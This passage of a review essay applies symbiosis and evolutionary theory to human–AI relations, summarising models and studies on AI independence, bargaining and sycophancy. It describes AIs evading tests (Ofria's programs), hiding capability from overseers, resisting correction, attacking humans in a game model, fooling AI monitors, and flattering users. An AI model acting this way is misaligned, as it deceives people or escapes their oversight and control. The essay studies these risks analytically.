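Rainey warns that in every known transition of this kind, the parts lost autonomy. In the merger that produced complex cells, one partner gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion. Rainey argues that, under evolutionary theory, the lineage that starts a merger doesn't necessarily end up in control. He expects control to go to whichever part is best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information. If that part were AI, humans could become essential but subordinate.

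Rainey writes that "the autogenic origin of AI would confer no protection," meaning that AI would not be different from symbionts just because people made it. Once selection acts on human–AI combinations, those that leave the most descendants spread, whoever built their parts. A tumour that spreads between dogs is a biological precedent for part of this claim. It began as a dog's own cells and now lives as a parasite on other dogs, so something that arose within a lineage can harm it.

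This argument shows that humans could become subordinate, but not how likely that is. Mitochondria and chloroplasts came under the control of the cell that enclosed them. A person and an AI have no obvious equivalent of the enclosing cell, so we can't infer from this precedent which of them would be in control. The warning also applies only if human–AI combinations acquire heredity. Humans might then have many descendants, which is one measure of success used for mitochondria, while losing almost all their autonomy.

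### The claim that only a merger can last

In a more hopeful version of the argument, merger is the only stable future in which people still matter. Supporters argue that competition would push people to give AI tools ever more freedom and to connect any AI they had tried to isolate. They also argue that an AI that ruled over humans would eventually have no reason to keep them. In their view, this leaves a single organism made of people, institutions and AI, in which no part can act without the others. They base this on the biological premise that only endosymbiotic relationships have lasted.

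Lasting cooperation doesn't require a merger. Plants and arbuscular fungi have cooperated as separate organisms for more than 400 million years, longer than aphids have housed *Buchnera*. Endosymbiotic relationships can also end. Cicadas replaced *Hodgkinia* with fungi, weevils replaced *Nardonella* with another bacterium, and *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria. Mergers that killed both partners would have left no descendants, so the long survival of mitochondria can't show how often mergers succeed.

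Mutual dependence does not lead to shared control. Most cells cannot live without mitochondria, yet host proteins control when mitochondria divide. Rainey's warning fits this case better than the hopeful argument does. Even if humans and AI became a single evolutionary individual, they would not necessarily form a single mind, because an evolutionary individual, such as an oak tree, need not have one. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) therefore treats the additional organisation that a human–AI combination would need to become a cognitive individual as a separate question.

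The hopeful argument's practical proposals are stronger than its biology. One is to require approval from several human-supervised systems before any AI can move money or launch weapons. Another is to train models so that they can't perform well without continuing human feedback. A third is to keep many competing AI systems in use. These measures would create dependence and partner choice without requiring humans and AI to merge.

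### Selection for AI that does without humans

Hendrycks thinks competition will favour AI systems that no longer need people, so he expects the opposite of a merger. He calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

His argument begins with ordinary business decisions. A firm gives an AI a task and has people check the results. After months without having to correct it, the firm drops the checks to save money, then gives the AI broader goals, a bank account and authority over staff. Firms that refuse to do this lose business to firms that don't. Once AI surpasses people in every respect, adding a person to a group of AIs makes the group's decisions worse, as adding toddlers to a jury would.

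The same competition affects which AI systems survive. If one system is easy to switch off and daily operations depend so heavily on another that switching it off would be costly, people are more likely to keep using and copying the second. Similarly, an AI instructed not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed never to break it, so it may earn more for its owner.

Hendrycks notes that developers moved from older programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, to deep learning because it performed better. Engineers could inspect the older programs' rules, but a deep learning system learns from data and its workings are hard to interpret. This is good evidence that competition can make AI harder to oversee, but it is not evidence of selection for self-preservation. In another of his examples, selection by users instead favored products that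 served them better. People abandoned the web browser Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure, even though Microsoft had made it hard to remove.

### Selection by developers as domestication

Boudry and Friederich think AI development resembles domestication more than evolution in the wild, because people control which systems get copied. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by not breeding from aggressive ones. These dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, since they vary, inherit their traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, but they have not become selfish in Hendrycks's sense. Boudry and Friederich also note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models.

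They also dispute that competition must make a technology more dangerous. Flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, because customers, regulators and courts penalised unsafe airlines. But breeders can have dangerous aims. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

A breeder may also select for the wrong trait. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that users' preferences make AI submissive or sycophantic rather than domineering. Hendrycks also expects AI to become sycophantic, because people reward answers they believe are right, including some that are wrong. An AI that confirms a user's delusions may please the user and still do harm. Domestication can therefore prevent the conflict Hendrycks fears without producing a mutualism.

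### When breeding would give way to undirected competition

Animals go feral when they escape and choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI could become dangerously selfish if it copied itself without supervision and competed for resources over many generations. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish creatures. He considers it a better-founded reason for worry than the theory that almost any goal would lead an intelligent system to seek power and preserve itself.

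*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry replied that the paper overstates how close AI is to the ecosystem scenario. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that breeding can fail even while people remain in control, because people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare disasters.

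AI developers, like breeders, can't select against a trait that never appears in their tests, and tests can easily miss a rare failure. If an AI fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. If customers then use the AI ten million times, they can expect about 100 disasters.

Selection can also produce behaviour that defeats a test. Rainey describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria with simple programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed for computer time. Ofria wanted to remove mutants that multiplied faster than their parents, so he measured how fast each new mutant multiplied in a separate test environment. Mutants soon evolved that stopped multiplying during the test. They passed, returned to the main population and took it over. Ofria then varied the test conditions at random, but other mutants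 evolved that passed those tests too.

The experiment weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's replies. They argue that an AI would hide selfish aims from its developers only if it already had such aims, so the argument that selection creates selfishness would be circular. They also think developers would probably respond as selfishness built up over many generations. Ofria's programs had no aims, and they evolved to pass the test even though he responded. However, the programs copied themselves automatically, whereas developers decide which AI models to copy.

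That difference could shrink. Müller and colleagues cite preprints in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security weaknesses in other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution. Natural selection would also require heritable differences among the copies that affect how often they are copied.

Even if no AI escaped, breeding could give way to undirected competition if each developer controlled its own models but nobody controlled the overall result. If a risky trait makes a model more profitable, a developer that removes it loses customers to one that doesn't, unless customers can see the risk or the law penalises it. Airline passengers hear about crashes, but AI customers may not notice harm that appears late or falls on people who never bought the product. A misaligned variant can then spread if its market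 advantage outweighs its losses from screening.

Boudry and Friederich accept that undirected selection is only one way people could lose control of AI. Another is to let AI breed its own successors. They argue that an AI that planned its successors would not be evolving blindly, so there would be no reason to expect animal-like selfishness. But the plan would follow the AI's goals, which might conflict with what is good for humans.

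Regulators would need a way to tell when an AI system was leaving human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but hard to apply without measurable thresholds. They propose that assessments of a system's risks include its capacity to evolve.

### How AI differs from symbionts

AI differs from symbionts in ways that can either strengthen or weaken the case for concern.

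Engineers can remove a trait from an AI on purpose or replace the whole system, which weakens the claim that selfishness will build up gradually. But this control also weakens a biological safeguard, which is that dependence is hard to reverse. *Buchnera* can't leave its aphid because it would have to regain hundreds of lost genes, whereas an AI that depended on people for some task might lose that dependence in a single update. Mutual dependence is therefore likely to be less secure with AI than with a long-established endosymbiont.

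Because AI models can be copied without random errors, they can differ only if someone redesigns them or they go on learning. This gives developers more control than an animal breeder has. AI also need not accumulate harmful mutations as *Buchnera* does, so humans can't count on AI to deteriorate. If a harmful variant succeeds, it can spread without losing the traits that made it successful.

Rapid evolution mostly works against humans if nobody directs selection. Hendrycks suggests that many AI generations could fit into a few minutes. In the model by Jäger and colleagues, a host with a much faster-evolving partner generally had to be able to discriminate from the start. By analogy, people would need reliable tests before AI began to evolve by itself. Speed can help when humans control selection, because developers can correct a fault within weeks, whereas a dog breeder would need years.

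AI can also pass on traits acquired in training. A dog that learns not to bite doesn't pass the lesson to its puppies through its genes, but developers can give every copy of a model what the original learned. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute that publicised the work of Müller and colleagues, lists this as one reason AI could evolve unusually fast. Copying makes both good and bad behaviour easier to spread. It also allows a trait to become common without selection favouring it, so the spread of a harmful trait would not by itself be evidence that AI was evolving as symbionts do.

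Foresight is the difference that most clearly favours humans. A legume can respond only to nodules it already has, whereas people can forbid a dangerous design before anyone builds it. But an AI could also use foresight, by predicting how its developers will judge it and behaving well only during tests. And people do not always act on what they foresee. Müller and colleagues point out that before COVID-19 appeared, scientists knew all the plausible routes by which a new animal disease could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have restricted those routes. They want governments to regulate AI's capacity to evolve before the danger is obvious, to avoid a similar failure.

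## Formal models of exchange between humans and AI

An AI that served only its own goals might still cooperate with people if it gained from it, just as rhizobia can supply a legume with nitrogen without caring about the plant. Some economists and legal scholars therefore hope that trade will keep the partnership good for people, whatever AI systems want. Mohseni tested this hope with a mathematical model, in which trade alone can leave people better off only while AI still needs enough of what people supply.

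### Comparative advantage

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people could still be paid to work even if AI became better than them at every task. The argument relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that a worker should do whatever job requires giving up the least valuable alternative, even if someone else could do that job better.

Smith imagines an amount of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour by running an AI doctor, or $2,000 by running an AI engineer. A human doctor would produce $200 in the same hour. Running the engineer produces $1,000 more than running the AI doctor, so the owner of the computing power does better to leave patients to the human doctor, even though the AI doctor would produce five times as much value.

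Cheaper computing doesn't by itself defeat this argument, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI and so gives up more by using it for minor tasks. But comparative advantage doesn't determine how much people earn. Smith cites a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task that only people could do.

The argument also requires AI to be limited by something that doesn't limit people, such as computing power, which human brains don't use. Energy and land don't qualify because people need them too. If AI's owners could turn more energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Similar things have happened in markets before. Agribusiness, for example, uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short.

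Smith considers this outcome unlikely. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy seems to limit computing. He also expects most governments to intervene if lives are at stake. When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called well-paid jobs possible, not certain, and he supported laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land. His argument also assumes that people own AI and receive its profits, and he warns that this might not always be true.

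### Contract and property rights for AI

In the law-review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider an AI whose goals differ from its owner's. The law treats the AI as property, so its owner may switch it off or retrain it at any time. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to stop it.

They model this conflict as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack aims to disempower the other side permanently. Each cell of the table lists the AI's payoff first.

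| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, humans and the AI each get more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get a payoff of 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if they left each other alone. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down and has nothing more to lose.

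A right not to be deleted would give the AI something to lose, but Salib and Goldstein think the resulting peace would be fragile. In their example, humans exploit the AI for a payoff of 3,500, and the AI obeys because it gets 1,500 by obeying and would get only 1,000 by fighting. If humans then left it alone, the AI could get 5,000 by attacking them. Humans also can't credibly promise to keep respecting such a right as AI becomes more capable.

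Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small trades, such as computing time in return for a new vaccine. Each trade would benefit both sides, and an attack would end all future trade.

In Salib and Goldstein's example of a sale, an enforceable contract raises each side's payoff from 1 to 3. If the two games used the same units, 1,000 such trades would make up for the 2,000 that an AI gives up by not attacking peaceful humans. An AI that expected to need people for only 500 more trades would still gain by attacking. The proposal therefore depends on people having something to sell for a long time, which they expect partly because of comparative advantage.

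They limit the argument to AI of "moderate power", which has some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in a fight. An AI that could reliably defeat humanity might need nothing from humans. They also acknowledge that some of their conclusions depend on the payoffs they chose.

### Mutualism under governance

Chakraborty proposes "conditional mutualism", in which people and AI develop together under institutions that keep the exchange reciprocal and reversible. Chakraborty rejects the idea, familiar from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, that coexistence means machines obeying fixed rules. The model uses differential equations to represent physical, psychological and social relations. These include what each side supplies to the other, the harm from conflict, each side's freedom to develop, and a governance term that stabilises the system.

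Chakraborty proves that, under stated assumptions, the system has a single equilibrium and converges to it from any starting point. In simulations, governed mutualism scores highly on an index of coexistence, with almost no domination by either side. Too little or too much governance can lead to domination, lock in an arrangement with small benefits, or suppress development.

These results support governance as a stabilising condition, but they don't show that people could maintain it, because governance is an input to the equations. If AI became powerful enough to weaken the institutions behind that governance, the proof would no longer apply.

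### How Mohseni's model works

Mohseni asks what gives people the power to keep a good bargain. The model divides one unit of resources between humanity and AI, treating each as a single party for most purposes. It assumes only that AI acts as if it pursued goals, not that it has feelings or conscious desires.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Humans' share of the resources, from 0 to 1 |
| s | How productive resources are in human hands: 1 before AI, more with it |
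| k | The AI's capability, or output towards its own goal per unit of resources |
| θ | The AI's independence, or the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human work |
| m | The share humans must get to keep their work and institutions going |
| δ | The fraction of their earlier welfare that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| γ | The AI's loss if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its maximum output |
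| p | The AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |
| α | The AI's alignment, from 0 to 1 |

Human welfare is

1 − e^(−sx).

Before AI, humans had all the resources (x = 1) and a productivity of 1, so their welfare in the no-interaction baseline was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63.

The AI's output towards its own goal is k(1 − x) if humans get at least the share m. If they get less, their work stops and the AI's output falls to θk(1 − x). An AI with θ = 0 can produce nothing without people, and one with θ = 1 doesn't need them at all. The AI's total payoff is

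(1 − α) × its goal output + α × human welfare.

An AI with α = 0 gives people resources only in exchange for what they supply. The AI's no-interaction baseline is what it would get with all the resources and no human help. This comparison covers only production, because without people the AI would never have existed.

The disagreement point is how well each side would do if bargaining failed now. For humans it is (1 − δ) × 0.63, where 0.63 is their welfare before AI and δ is the fraction of it they would lose. If δ = 0.5, their disagreement point is about 0.32. Any agreement that gives them more than that is better for them than failure, but one that gives them less than 0.63 still leaves them worse off than before AI. The captive symbiont in Law and Dieckmann's model was in the same position.

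The agreed share is the one that maximises

(humans' gain)^(1 − p) × (AI's gain)^p,

where each side measures its gain from its disagreement point. Economists call this the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. As p rises, the agreement moves towards the share the AI likes best among those that humans will accept.

### When exchange works without alignment

Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans (α = 0) and neither side can harm the other. Working alone with all the resources, the AI produces θk. If it gives humans a share x that keeps them working, it produces k(1 − x). It gains from the partnership only if

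k(1 − x) > θk, which means x < 1 − θ.

The AI will therefore give humans no more than 1 − θ, the fraction of its output that depends on them. Humans need more than the share that restores their earlier welfare, which Mohseni's formula puts at 1/s. They must also get at least m, or their work stops. A share that benefits both sides exists only if

θ < 1 − (the larger of 1/s and m).

Capability, k, cancels out because a more capable AI produces more both with people and without them. The result depends on how far the AI can manage without people.

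If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands (s = 5), humans need a share of 0.2 to match their earlier welfare. Suppose they need only 0.05 to keep their work going. If the AI's independence is 0.5, any share between 0.2 and 0.5 benefits both sides. Exchange fails once independence reaches 0.8, because the AI will then give up no more than 0.2. At 0.9 it will give up at most 0.1, which is enough to keep human work going but leaves human welfare at 0.39, or 38% below its earlier level.

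Comparative advantage doesn't remove this limit. It implies that people add something to what AI can produce, so θ is below 1. But if they add 5% and need 20% of the resources, an AI that doesn't care about them does better without them.

Mohseni and Smith differ here mainly over what limits AI. In Mohseni's formula, the AI can use every unit of energy or land that humans give up. If a shortage of chips limited AI instead, as Smith thinks likely, it might have little use for extra energy and so lose little by leaving it to people. The two arguments are compatible, but under Smith's, people have lasting protection only if the chip shortage lasts or the law reserves resources for them.

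Competition among AI systems for human partners can raise the human share, just as it raises a scarce partner's share in a biological market, but it doesn't remove the limit either. No AI will bid more than people add to its output, so if independence is 0.9, the bidding stops at 0.1 however many AIs take part. If the AIs are copies of one model, they might not compete at all.

### How a bargain can leave humans worse off

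Even if a mutually beneficial share exists, the two sides may not agree on it. Suppose again that s = 5 and independence is 0.5, and that humans would lose half their earlier welfare if bargaining failed. With equal bargaining power (p = 0.5), humans get a share of about 0.24 and a welfare of 0.70, above the baseline of 0.63. If the AI's bargaining power rises to 0.8 while its need for people stays the same, the human share falls to 0.15 and human welfare to 0.53, below the baseline, and the AI gets most of the benefit of cooperation.

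As the AI's bargaining power approaches 1, humans get only the minimum needed for them to accept the agreement or to keep working, whichever is higher. In this example, their welfare is 0.32, half of what it was before AI. They would get the same even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. Without alignment, some share would have benefited both sides in 62.3% of them, but the agreement did so in only 36.8%. These results show that the AI's dependence on people isn't enough to protect them, though the percentages aren't probabilities because they depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose.

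An AI that no longer needed people might leave them alone, and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that it would also have less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that if humans would lose nothing when bargaining failed (δ = 0), they could keep the welfare they had before AI, even though the mutualism would be over. But an AI could still harm people without starting a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials they had before.

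### Institutions and the power to impose costs

People could also protect themselves by making a breakdown costly for the AI. If γ is the fraction of its maximum output that the AI would lose, an AI without alignment will accept a share that restores human welfare only if

1/s < 1 − θ + γ.

At full independence and s = 5, humans would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of what the AI could produce. A fixed threat deters less as AI becomes more capable. If humans can destroy 50 units of output, γ is 0.5 when the AI's capability is 100, but only 0.05 when it is 1,000. Even if the threat kept the peace, the relationship wouldn't be a mutualism, because the AI would do better if there were no people.

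Mohseni applies this result to institutions. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live on income from their property as long as everyone, including AI, accepted the law. Contract rights, like those Salib and Goldstein propose, support peace while future trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules. Once the AI no longer depends on people, it gains nothing from trading with them, and the law must rely on penalties. If people can no longer impose large enough penalties, something else must enforce the law. That could be another AI, in which case people depend on its goals, or a constraint built into the first AI, which is a form of alignment.

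Contract rights could still be useful while people retain power, which is the period Salib and Goldstein deliberately consider. A safe route through that period would be valuable. Mohseni objects to relying on such rights after it ends.

### Which humans keep their leverage

People have leverage when they control something the AI can't get elsewhere. If several identical groups can supply the same labour, they undercut one another until whichever group supplies it gets no more than its disagreement point. AI might then depend completely on human labour while the people who provide it are worse off than before.

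Mohseni illustrates this with an elite of 5% of the population that controls AI's supply of computing. The elite stays above its baseline without any alignment until the AI's independence exceeds 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when independence is only 0.5. This gap comes from assuming that other people have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If they matched the elite in both, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

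In *Gradual disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about whole societies. As Mohseni summarises it, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on people's work and thinking, and automation removes that reason. Similarly, research on oil-rich states has found that governments that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. People could therefore lose influence even if AI never acted on goals of its own. The second party in Mohseni's model would then be the people who control AI, and α would measure how much they care about everyone else.

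### How much alignment humans would need

When the AI is fully independent and can't be harmed, people can match their earlier welfare only if it cares about them. Suppose it also has full bargaining power. Giving humans slightly more reduces the goal part of its payoff by (1 − α) × k per unit of resources. The gain in human welfare adds α × s × e^(−sx). At the share of 0.2 that humans need, with s = 5, this gain is α × 1.84. The AI will give them more than 0.2 only if

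α > k / (k + 1.84).

The required alignment is 0.35 at a capability of 1, 0.84 at 10 and 0.98 at 100. A more capable AI gives up more of its own goal for each unit it leaves to people, so it must care more about them. Most of this requirement remains without full bargaining power. For a mutualism with a fully independent AI, Mohseni's more general formula gives minimum alignments of 0.24, 0.76 and 0.97 at the same capabilities, however the two sides bargain.

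Alignment values depend on the units of the two payoffs, so an alignment of 0.98 doesn't mean that an AI behaves well 98% of the time. If we doubled every score for human welfare, the requirement at a capability of 10 would fall from 0.84 to 0.73, although it would describe the same behaviour. With any fixed choice of units, the requirement approaches 1 as capability grows.

That result assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. If its goals can be satisfied, it may need much less alignment. Mohseni repeated the calculations with a goal whose value didn't grow with capability. Among cases where the AI had high independence and bargaining power and humans had much to lose, the median required alignment fell from 0.98 to 0.51.

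Economic growth could also reduce the resources needed to support people. If human productivity rose in proportion to the AI's capability (s = 5k), the required alignment would stay at 0.35. But at a capability of 100, people would have to live as well as before on 0.2% of the resources. Technology can reduce the land, food and energy they need only up to a point.

Even an AI with modest goals might resist correction. Mohseni considers people who value both what they consume and the power to correct AI. Suppose they value the two equally and the AI values its goal at the maximum of 1. The AI then accepts full human control only if its alignment is at least 0.5 when people would use that control to correct it half the time, or at least 0.67 when they would always correct it. Better oversight requires more alignment because the AI gives up more by accepting it.

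An AI might also learn to care about something that only partly tracks human welfare, such as users' approval. If this measure reflects only a tenth of any change in welfare, then in the model an AI with an alignment of 0.98 towards it bargains like one with an alignment of 0.83 towards welfare itself.

### Selection against aligned AI

An aligned AI gives people resources that a misaligned one would keep. If AI variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, aligned variants are at a disadvantage. Sanctions on misaligned variants can offset this, as sanctions on uncooperative symbionts can for helpful ones. In Mohseni's model, a sanction is any loss imposed on a misaligned variant, including when customers leave it or its developer retires it.

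Suppose aligned variants leave humans a share of 0.2 and keep 0.8, while misaligned variants try to keep everything. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources, so it keeps 1 − σq on average. Misaligned variants spread if

σ × q < 0.2.

If detection means losing everything (σ = 1), monitors must catch more than one misaligned variant in five.

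The danger increases if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because fewer monitors do their job as misaligned variants spread. If the detection rate is 0.5 when every variant is aligned and z is the misaligned share, the rate becomes 0.5 × (1 − z). The tipping point is z = 0.6, where the detection rate falls to 0.2. When z is 0.5, the detection rate is 0.25 and the misaligned share shrinks, but when z is 0.7, the rate is only 0.15 and misaligned variants take over. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they check.

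One well-aligned AI can't make up for less aligned ones by being generous. If several AIs care about people, each benefits when another gives to people, so those that care less can keep their resources and grow. In the model, if even one AI with resources falls short of the required alignment, the human share eventually drops to 0.2 or less.

This result assumes that variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. Developers might instead copy the variants that serve people best, as Boudry and Friederich expect. Such choices count as sanctions in Mohseni's condition, but the condition doesn't show how strong those sanctions would be.

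### Stopping AI before it becomes independent

People might halt development while they still have leverage. In a two-stage version of the model, they do so whenever they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than the present one. Halting can harm both sides if some later division would have benefited both. The AI could prevent the halt by promising people a good share, but it can't credibly commit to keeping that promise once it is stronger. Mohseni therefore suggests building ways to bind AI to future terms before people lose the ability to stop it.

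Moderate alignment can make wasteful halts more common. In Mohseni's example, an AI with capability 2 might develop into one with capability 100. Humans halted it wastefully in 65% of the later states tested when its alignment was 0, but in 86% when it was 0.8, because the partly aligned AI had treated them so well in the first stage that they had more to lose by continuing. Wasteful halts disappeared only when alignment exceeded about 0.995.

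People also need to know how capable the AI has become. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned AI has a reason to hide its ability. Suppose continued operation is worth 10 to the AI and tests expose concealment 80% of the time. Hiding is then worth 2 on average, so the AI gains from it if the burden of hiding is less than 2. In the model, when capable AIs aren't too common, all of them hide, aligned or not, so hiding isn't evidence of misalignment. Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt AI shouldn't depend on capability alone.

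### What the model assumes about future AI

Mohseni assumes that AI will become independent of people and proves what follows from that. Mohseni also assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it gains bargaining power, and people lose more from conflict with it and find it harder to inflict significant losses on it.

AI would become independent of people only if it could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. If the economy kept creating new tasks that only people could do, AI might keep depending on them. Trade could then remain good for people indefinitely, if they kept enough bargaining power. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of AI's labour, chips and power still requires people, as well as how capable AI is.

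The formula for independence is also a simplification. In the model, AI's productivity falls suddenly when humans get less than the share m, whereas real work might decline gradually. Bargaining between two single parties leaves out alliances between some people and some AIs. These simplifications make the numerical thresholds unreliable as forecasts, but they matter less for the basic argument that an unaligned AI has no reason to give people more than their cooperation is worth to it, unless they can impose costs on it.

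### Measuring information flow in a "parasitic" chatbot

*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* studies an exchange of information instead of resources. It simulates a user, a chatbot and the user's surroundings, each with two possible states. The user, for example, has either good or limited knowledge of a task. Over repeated rounds, the user learns which prompts bring the highest reward.

The researchers measured entropy, which is uncertainty about a state. If the user is equally likely to be in either of two states, the entropy is 1 bit. If one state has a probability of 90%, it is 0.47 bits. They also measured mutual information, which is how much knowing the user's state reduces uncertainty about the chatbot's, and transfer entropy, which is how much one party's past helps to predict the other's next state. Transfer entropy indicates the direction in which information flows.

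In one simulation, information flowed strongly from the user to the chatbot but hardly at all the other way. The chatbot's entropy fell while the user's stayed high. The researchers interpreted this as parasitism because the chatbot used information from the user to become more predictable, while the user learned almost nothing from the chatbot.

This isn't parasitism in the biological sense, because a chatbot can learn from a user without harming them. The researchers also set the simulation so that the chatbot barely influenced the user, although their worry is that people will rely on chatbots until they can't work well without them. They acknowledge that they haven't yet calibrated the model with real-world data. An experiment to detect the harm they describe would have to measure how well people perform a task alone before and after a period of using a chatbot, and include a group that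 never used one.

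## Observations of AI in use: which stabilising conditions are present

Recent experiments on how AI affects its users, together with test reports and companies' own decisions, give a first indication of whether the conditions that stabilise mutualisms in nature also hold between people and AI. Most of this evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns chatbots and coding assistants.

### Whether users can tell a helpful system from a pleasing one

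Partner choice favours helpful partners only if the chooser can recognise them. With chatbots, the main obstacle to recognising them is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, flatter them or approve of their actions even when criticism would serve them better. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 leading models 2,000 online forum posts in which people asked whether they were at fault in a personal conflict. The forum's readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

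The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. People who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Yet they rated its answers as better, said they were 13% more likely to return to it, and often described it as "objective" or "honest".

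People can recognise flattery when asked about it, but find it harder to notice while working on something else. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved technical problems with both kinds of chatbot and largely missed the difference. One blamed poor results on having asked uninformed questions. Another had a mistaken theory about the task and rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it disagreed.

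Some users may prefer the pleasing system. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

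Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both accuracy and approval. They made four versions of one model by giving it different instructions. All four scored 53–54% on a general knowledge test. In a second test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the version without special instructions with 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version with 8.7%.

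In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of these versions. On average, they rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respectfulness and the most sycophantic one 4.47. They also found the accurate version less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the version without special instructions.

Naveed and Fain's four chatbot versions had the same knowledge, so sycophancy did not come from a lack of ability. People approved less of the accurate version. If approval decides which models people use and developers copy, honest models could be at a disadvantage, much as helpful rhizobia are because they use energy to fix nitrogen. But the instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked the accurate version's manner more than its honesty, and a more tactful model might be both accurate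 and popular.

### Whether sycophantic AI is worse than no AI

A sycophantic chatbot may still be better for its user than no chatbot, just as a mediocre strain of rhizobia may be better for a plant than none. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people. Each person considered ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and first said which way they were leaning. Before deciding, they talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one, or used no AI.

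The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers slightly more accurate on tasks that had a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The likely explanation is that the chatbot gave users enough new information to outweigh its bias.

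This result is especially useful because the group without AI provides a no-interaction baseline. Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots, so their experiment can show that one is worse than the other, but not that either leaves people worse off than they would be alone. However, a chatbot may have more useful information about an investment than about a quarrel in which it is given only one side's account.

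The studies also seem to disagree about what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in approval between the ordinary version and the sycophantic ones. Both results are consistent with users wanting only a limited amount of flattery, which ordinary models already provide. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer ones.

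Harm could also build up slowly. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people who used a neutral chatbot. The difference is small, and the sycophantic chatbot's users spent no less time with other people.

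### Whether users can leave: the retirement of GPT-4o

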